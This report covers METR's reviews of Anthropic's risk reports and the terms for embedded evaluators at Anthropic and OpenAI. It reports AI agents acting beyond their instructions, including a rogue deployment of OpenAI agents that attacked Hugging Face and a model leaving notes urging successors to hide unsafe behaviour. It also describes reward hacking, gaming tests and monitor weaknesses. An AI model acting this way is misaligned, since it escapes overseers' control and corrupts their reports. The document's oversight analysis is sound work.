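- The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached one of its danger levels. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
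- Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk.
- One of those five employees had never directly given a negative answer, so it was wrong to report that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) counted the last of these as a significant issue in the original version of its review and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It found the error because it returned to the same survey with better evidence, which is the most direct benefit of repetition in the series.

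METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. AI might come to do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not fully replace any researcher, but it could make progress much faster and bring many of the same dangers. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

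METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. It relied on its own measurements of the model, and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. An evaluator has no such record of public use for a model that is new or kept for internal use.

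METR noted that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The verdict of 8 May therefore left out Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In a later statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had models in Mythos Preview's class in February.

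Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either review. It did not do so, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have had reason to ask questions if it had not been published. METR wanted future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Two parts of it correspond to METR's earlier objections, though METR may not have prompted either. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic had also updated its danger threshold for automated AI research, and the company now addressed how much AI had sped up its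 own work. It considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The size of this speedup is closer to what METR had wanted to know in May than whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" in February to "low". The assessment centred on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. METR had pointed to months of uneventful public use of Opus 4.6, but nobody could do the same for Model 2 because Anthropic had no plans to release it.

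METR's review of this part of the report, published on 20 October, was the least thorough of the five by its own description. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and state that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In 2025 METR had also had test data, a completed checklist and interviews, so a year of reviews had evidently not guaranteed it more access each time. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun the review before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic still had a veto but removed nothing, and METR made small changes after the company's comments without altering any conclusion. In a heading, thezvi summarised the result as METR questioning the report's methodology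 but affirming that the risk was low.

The review of 5 November rested on far more evidence. It was part of a longer study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, for which the company gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. By this time METR employees were also working inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This finding matters more than a complaint about weak reasoning, because developers use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions. It came nearly four months after 15 July.

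In a companion report, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with and without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review. Based on the companion report and Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

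The inside evidence seems to have changed minds at METR. thezvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the OpenAI investigation, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. thezvi was less impressed, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. But a company's claims about its own progress can also serve as advertising, so the public has more reason to believe them when a sceptical outsider reaches the same view after seeing the data.

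The publication terms had also improved. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. But the redactions now covered more important material. In March, METR had written that the withheld information had little influence on its conclusions. In November, the public version of the companion report left out some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust, even though METR had learned more than in any earlier review.

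### The Frontier Risk Report

When an outsider reviews a company's risk report, the company chooses which questions and models the review covers. METR tried to get around this in early 2026 by writing its own risk assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR intended to repeat the assessment at intervals, regardless of model releases, so a company could not keep a powerful model out of it by delaying the model's release.

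Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the unedited chain of thought. Each company also told METR how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions after their comments. METR employees also tested the internal systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

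METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' *means* (the harmful things they were able to do), *motive* (whether they might try) and *opportunity* (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. Four months after the assessment period ended, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face without permission. METR had not been able to predict where the danger would appear, and the case is not a perfect match because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, but it fits METR's view that agents could already sustain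 unsanctioned activity for a while.

The pilot had weak protection against a company that wanted to game it. METR acknowledged that it "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently at any time before approving the disclosure of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR reported these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

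METR also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. The same need influenced the later OpenAI investigation. During the pilot, METR objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a reader might reasonably want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

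METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By 20 November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed a second exercise, dated August to October 2026, among its past exercises. METR also proposes there that developers work with it to produce evidence on three subjects. The first is what can be learned about a developer's models from its internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing signs of something worse. The second is whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and the third is how much AI is speeding up the growth of its models' capabilities.

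## METR's employee-level access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic granted six METR staff members employee-level access and gave up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic's chief executive had promised a little under five weeks earlier to bring outside evaluators into the company. For most of its first year of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, METR had seen only what the company chose to send.

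### Amodei's pledge of September 2026

Dario Amodei made the promise on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he attributed recent advances mainly to recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Clubic reports that the first step of his plan was to embed evaluators in the leading companies, and he named METR as a suitable evaluator. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported the idea.

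A slowdown needs outside evaluators because people outside a company can't otherwise tell how fast it is developing AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, has pointed out that most of the research happens inside the leading companies, which makes it hard for policymakers to judge how quickly AI is advancing. If Anthropic promised to slow down, its competitors would probably want an outsider to confirm that it had.

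Anthropic described the evaluators' role more fully on 18 September, when it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company wrote that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could then report incidents, identify blind spots and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, the check that outsiders had carried out least. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them, so each company had to negotiate the details with its evaluators.

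In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control in the negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. Information that is a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

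### What the six evaluators can see

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justified the arrangement much as Brundage and colleagues had justified auditing. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show evaluators the confidential material and have them give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

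The six METR employees work on Anthropic laptops and have roughly the same tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on misalignment risk. This should remove one of the main weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, in which the team had to request every record and was sometimes refused. People who can search internal systems and talk to colleagues may also find problems they would not have known to ask about.

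Encouraging staff to talk to METR is weaker than the private interviews METR had proposed, because an employee with doubts about a safety decision may speak less freely if a manager could learn of the conversation. Reuters' report of the terms mentions neither private interviews nor the other protection METR had asked for, a deadline for publication.

Three kinds of information remain off limits:

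- *Customer data.* Anthropic has obvious privacy reasons for this exclusion, but it could make it harder to study how models behave when customers use them.
- *Legally privileged material*, meaning confidential communications with lawyers. Companies often involve lawyers in their inquiries into serious incidents, so this exclusion could matter most just after something has gone wrong.
- *Model architecture*, the design of the network itself. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says that it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

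The fear of leaks is reasonable because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information in either case.

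Anthropic has also limited who at METR can see the material. The team works under binding confidentiality agreements, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic, but colleagues outside the team can't check its reasoning against the confidential evidence, and METR can't easily use what the six learn to understand another developer's models.

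### What METR may publish

The publication rule works in three steps:

1. METR writes its own assessment of Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication.
2. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance.
3. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

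METR also said that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations. These terms are better for the public than those of the OpenAI investigation, where OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They are also better than the terms of METR's 20 October review, for which Anthropic still had a veto.

Press accounts differ on which categories of information Anthropic may redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) presents these as limits on what employees may share with METR, and describes the redaction categories only as narrow and predefined. The difference matters because Anthropic's announcement also calls information about training and computing power commercially sensitive. If the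 redaction categories include those subjects, Anthropic could remove much of the evidence on how dangerous its models are becoming and how fast.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that does much of its reasoning inside the network and writes less of it down. METR notices that the model solves hard problems with a very short chain of thought and asks why. The answer concerns the model's architecture, so under the rule Anthropic must first decide whether to share it.

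If Anthropic shares the explanation, METR can test what follows from the design. METR might find, for example, that Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitoring catches far less misbehaviour than the company assumed in its risk report, and write a draft containing this finding, the test results and a description of the design. Anthropic can have the description removed, but it can't block the assessment just because the finding is embarrassing. METR can then tell readers that a technical explanation is missing and that it thinks they needed it. If Anthropic refuses to share the explanation, METR can still publish its test results and say that limited access prevented it from explaining them.

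A finding may reveal the model's design. An expert at a rival company who reads that the model's chain of thought reveals unusually little could guess why. Anthropic might argue that the finding is information about architecture, while METR might reply that the public can't judge the risk without it. Reuters' report mentions no procedure for settling such a dispute. METR's right to object publicly gives Anthropic a reason to remove less, since unexplained gaps look bad, but an objection does not restore the missing text.

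Reuters also does not report how long the arrangement will last or under what conditions either side could end it. If Anthropic could end METR's access at short notice, the lack of a veto would matter less, because Anthropic could respond to a critical assessment by preventing METR from writing more with inside access.

### The three tiers

METR's terms do not apply to every evaluator that works with Anthropic. The company is building a system of three tiers:

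| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named in Reuters' report |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The largest difference for the public is between the first tier and the second, because the second gives the evaluator the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The third tier changes how much the evaluator can find out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and research risks in 2025 and early 2026 resembled the first tier, since they dealt with particular risks and Anthropic could veto them.

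SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

There is a good case for caution in SecureBio's field, because a detailed account of what a model gets right could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic could remove such details with the narrower power it has over METR's work. A requirement for approval also lets Anthropic withhold a general verdict, such as a judgement that its safeguards are inadequate, which would be of little use to a criminal. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own list of what an evaluator needs, which includes freedom to publish.

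Even the third tier may have too few staff. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argued that six people could not audit a company of Anthropic's size.

### What deep access revealed about Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published the companion report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It would be natural to take it as the first result of the October arrangement, but McCandlish described the work as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic was bringing in under its pledge. It had begun a month before Amodei's essay and had different publication terms. METR was therefore working with Anthropic under at least three sets of terms that autumn:

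| | Review of the risk report's misalignment section | Study of research acceleration | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 20 October | Published 5 November | Announced 15 October |
| Main access | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Extensive internal data and interviews | Internal tools and colleagues, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Veto | Redaction of any non-public information | Redaction within categories fixed in advance |

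The study is still the best evidence of what deep access to Anthropic can add. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

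METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

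METR's access to unreleased models made a difference. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi writes that someone looking only at the public models could still make that argument. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It reached this conclusion by comparing the public version with a private one and other confidential data, which a reviewer who had seen only the public report could not have done.

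METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training, according to Boston 25 News. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR considered substantially uncertain. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might happen soon. This judgement depends much more on interviews and confidential details than the measured rate does, so readers are less able to check it.

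### The redactions in the November study

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its redaction summary that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and reported that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

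McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The second reason is consistent with Amodei's call for a slower pace. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence was withheld for each reason.

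The missing evidence matters more because it was open to interpretation. METR reported that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they don't have access to it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this kind of dependence in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of evaluators "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted method for testing it. Developers do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on existing tests may mean only that training has taught the model to pass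 them. In her view, the field can't develop proper standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements, so the evidence should be public.

Cotra's argument identifies a limit of both the October and November terms. A ban on vetoes guarantees that the public will hear METR's verdict, but a verdict alone does little to help other researchers improve the methods behind it. METR could still have published a much fuller report on Anthropic's research under the October terms if the redaction categories are only the three that UA.News gives, since those do not automatically include information that might speed up competitors. If the categories also cover training methods and computing power, the embedded team's reports may have similar gaps.

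### Anthropic's own incidents

METR's right to publish on incidents as well as general risk may prove especially important. According to Infobae, the October announcement came amid a series of reports, beginning in late August, that AI agents had acted outside their instructions. Anthropic's models caused some of these incidents, including the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

In an outside investigation of these incidents, METR could examine the models' behaviour and also why Anthropic's first search missed the January case, who knew what at the time, and whether similar cases remain undiscovered. The investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to examine that company's safeguards or its own inquiry, but METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's practices, which could include both. Material that Anthropic's lawyers had handled might be unavailable to it.

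METR had not listed a report on Anthropic's incidents among its updates by 23 November. It may have published one without listing it, since the list omits the acceleration study of 5 November. The list does include testimony that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September about the attack on Hugging Face and patterns in agent risks across the industry.

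## Four embedded assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic set out its terms with METR, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for studying what happens inside an AI model. Each has its own question to answer and its own terms. None appears to have the access that METR has at Anthropic, or the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier.

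### What OpenAI promised in September

Altman made his promise on 12 September, in response to Anthropic's pledge of the same day. According to Boise State Public Radio, he promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, took this to include continued access. Balesni recalls, in a statement reproduced by thezvi, that outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements to what they could see in the week he left the company. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

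Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by 22 September OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a list of areas may keep assessors from spending weeks on unimportant questions, but it also lets the developer influence where they look, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could decide that alone.

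The November pilot is closer to the principles than to the pledge. OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a question, and OpenAI then granted the access it thought the question needed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government. thezvi noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and feared that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge.

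### Apollo Research: could a model work against its developer unnoticed?

Apollo Research has the most precisely defined task. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for *subversion*, Apollo's term for a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned with the developer's intentions and under the developer's control.

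OpenAI had already reported similar behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
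2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The first claim concerns *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automated or human grader rewards the better attempts. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If it can earn one by misleading the grader, training may teach it to mislead. Apollo had found in earlier work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for as this kind of training goes on.

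Apollo should be able to examine this directly. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with results from reinforcement learning runs that include the available reasoning and the rewards. It can also send questions to *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intermediate points in training. An evaluator who finds deceptive reasoning alongside a high reward can then ask earlier and later checkpoints the same question to see when the behavior began, which isn't possible with the finished model alone.

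The third claim is harder to establish because it requires showing that something never happened. Apollo will see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but a subtle attempt might not have been flagged. The fourth claim is already in some doubt. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had investigated why the chain of thought of OpenAI's "Astra-class" models had become harder to monitor, according to a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

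Two of the claims are also weaker than the versions Apollo had published six weeks earlier. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) said that strong tests suggest the model has no *propensity* for subversion. The November version of this second claim was that tests do not *elicit* subversion. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would satisfy the November wording even if it had the propensity that worried Apollo in October. Apollo had also written in October that subversive reasoning "would be detected", which was changed to "detectable" in November. Reasoning that a careful reader could spot is detectable even if OpenAI's monitors never flag it. Apollo uses the weaker terms in its own announcement too, so it may have judged that four months could not support the stronger ones.

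Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad. Apollo would find that promise hard to enforce, since an embarrassing record is often also confidential, and Apollo would have to dispute the stated reason without having seen the record. Its main protection is the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot.

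### METR: what went wrong in the largest training run?

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It may sample checkpoints, monitoring records and *rollouts* (records of a model's individual attempts at training and test tasks).

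This fills two of the largest gaps in the August report on the Hugging Face attack, which was written without any chance to question the main model or examine its training. But METR will be sampling from checkpoints OpenAI describes as "relevant", and the value of this access depends heavily on who decides which checkpoints qualify. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the August report turned out to be badly incomplete.

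OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, called the collaboration extremely narrow, though he thought the four projects were a reasonable first step. METR could still learn a lot about how misbehaviour arises from a thorough study of one run. If it found nothing alarming, however, that would be only weak evidence about models from other runs.

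The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, but had not settled its scope by 16 November. It would follow an exercise from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack those systems under strict terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained some of this transparency, as both can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's summary of METR's new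 work contains no separate publication terms, so the general protocol presumably applies.

### Transluce: are OpenAI's own tests any good?

Transluce will assess OpenAI's *alignment evaluations*, which are tests that OpenAI runs on its models after the main phase of training to look for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). If the tests are poor, a reassuring result is weak evidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, even if OpenAI reports the result honestly.

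Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the unedited chain of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). They can also run some of their own tests on the models.

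Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Publishing refusals is useful because they can reflect badly on OpenAI even when Transluce never learns what the refused material contained.

Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. It reviews and approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary concerns for a company giving outsiders access to its offices, though critics dislike any arrangement in which a company approves its own assessors.

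Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish anything about internal-only models, which is probably the more damaging restriction.

The public knows least about the models OpenAI hasn't released, and METR argued in January 2025 that such models can already be dangerous. If Transluce finds that a test works well on a released model but badly on a more capable internal one, it could publish only the result for the released model. The full finding will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over OpenAI will at least read it.

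Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. It and OpenAI plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and deeper access to the tests. That assessment would also cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, which matters because even excellent tests don't protect people if the company ignores the results.

### Goodfire: what is happening inside the models?

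Goodfire works on *interpretability*, the attempt to understand a model from its internal activity instead of its answers. Its researchers will use the company's platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Mother Jones complained that Goodfire promises "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems without defining it.

OpenAI says the primary audience for Goodfire's findings is its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work progresses. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and the description fits, because helping a company fix its models is valuable but doesn't give the public a verdict on them. An assessor that helps improve a training run also has some stake in that run looking good afterwards.

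thezvi relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may become a takeover target again.

### The common protocol

OpenAI wrote a protocol for all embedded assessments, with input from the assessors. The protocol has six parts, and the assessors' announcements show how several work in practice.

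Each engagement starts with *scoping*, which sets an agreed question and the access, resources and safety arrangements that go with it. Apollo's scope covers agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. The scope can change during an engagement. Transluce, for example, has the right to ask for more.

The work takes place in *a secure environment on OpenAI's site*. Like Anthropic's limits on METR's team, this guards against leaks.

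OpenAI controls *conversations with employees* most tightly. Apollo may talk to authorised employees selected by OpenAI, and can suggest others. If someone OpenAI hasn't authorised approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee can't raise a concern with Apollo privately.

Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. Transluce mentions no arbiter outside the organisation.

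The protocol also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally bars someone from certain jobs or assignments for a while after sensitive work. People in this field often change employers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang, another of the dismissed researchers, had led a team at UK AISI. An assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient, and one who leaves for a competitor takes knowledge with them.

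Finally, a *responsible disclosure period* precedes publication. The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and allows time to fix it. The delay makes good sense for a hole in a monitoring system that an agent or a criminal could exploit, but less for a finding that a model tends to deceive people. OpenAI may not know how to fix that tendency, and the public might want to hear about it sooner.

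### When OpenAI declines to confirm a fact

Under the protocol's rule on *attestation*, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation can therefore decide whether a fact becomes public, whereas METR had used attestations at Anthropic to fill gaps in its evidence.

Suppose Apollo is examining the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and OpenAI's monitoring records contain no such attempts. Then an engineer on the approved list mentions that the monitor for one widely used internal tool was off for ten days in the autumn. If the engineer is right, the records can't show whether a model attempted subversion in that tool during those ten days.

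Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the ten-day gap. If OpenAI does, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. But the gap may fall outside the agreed period, or OpenAI may withhold the logs on security grounds. Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusion about internal use. Readers would learn that the claim is less certain than it appears, but not that a monitor was off.

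A fair argument for the rule is that the engineer may have misremembered or confused the tool with another, and an assessor should not publish office talk as fact. The requirement also lets employees speak without checking everything they say for trade secrets. But OpenAI might decline the request because the engineer was wrong, because checking would take too long or because the truth is embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell which. The request could also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the gap.

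### The dismissal of three safety researchers

That last risk is real to OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it.

thezvi describes the ostensible reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and takes no position on whether it justified the dismissals. The three dispute that they did anything unusual. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues write that they acted within the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They also deny having been the source of a leak to The Information. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now cost people their jobs, they argue, everyone at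 OpenAI has to guess where the line is.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and which rules applied. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the dismissals as evidence against relying on self-policing. Koch's work helping AI whistleblowers speak out makes his sympathies clear.

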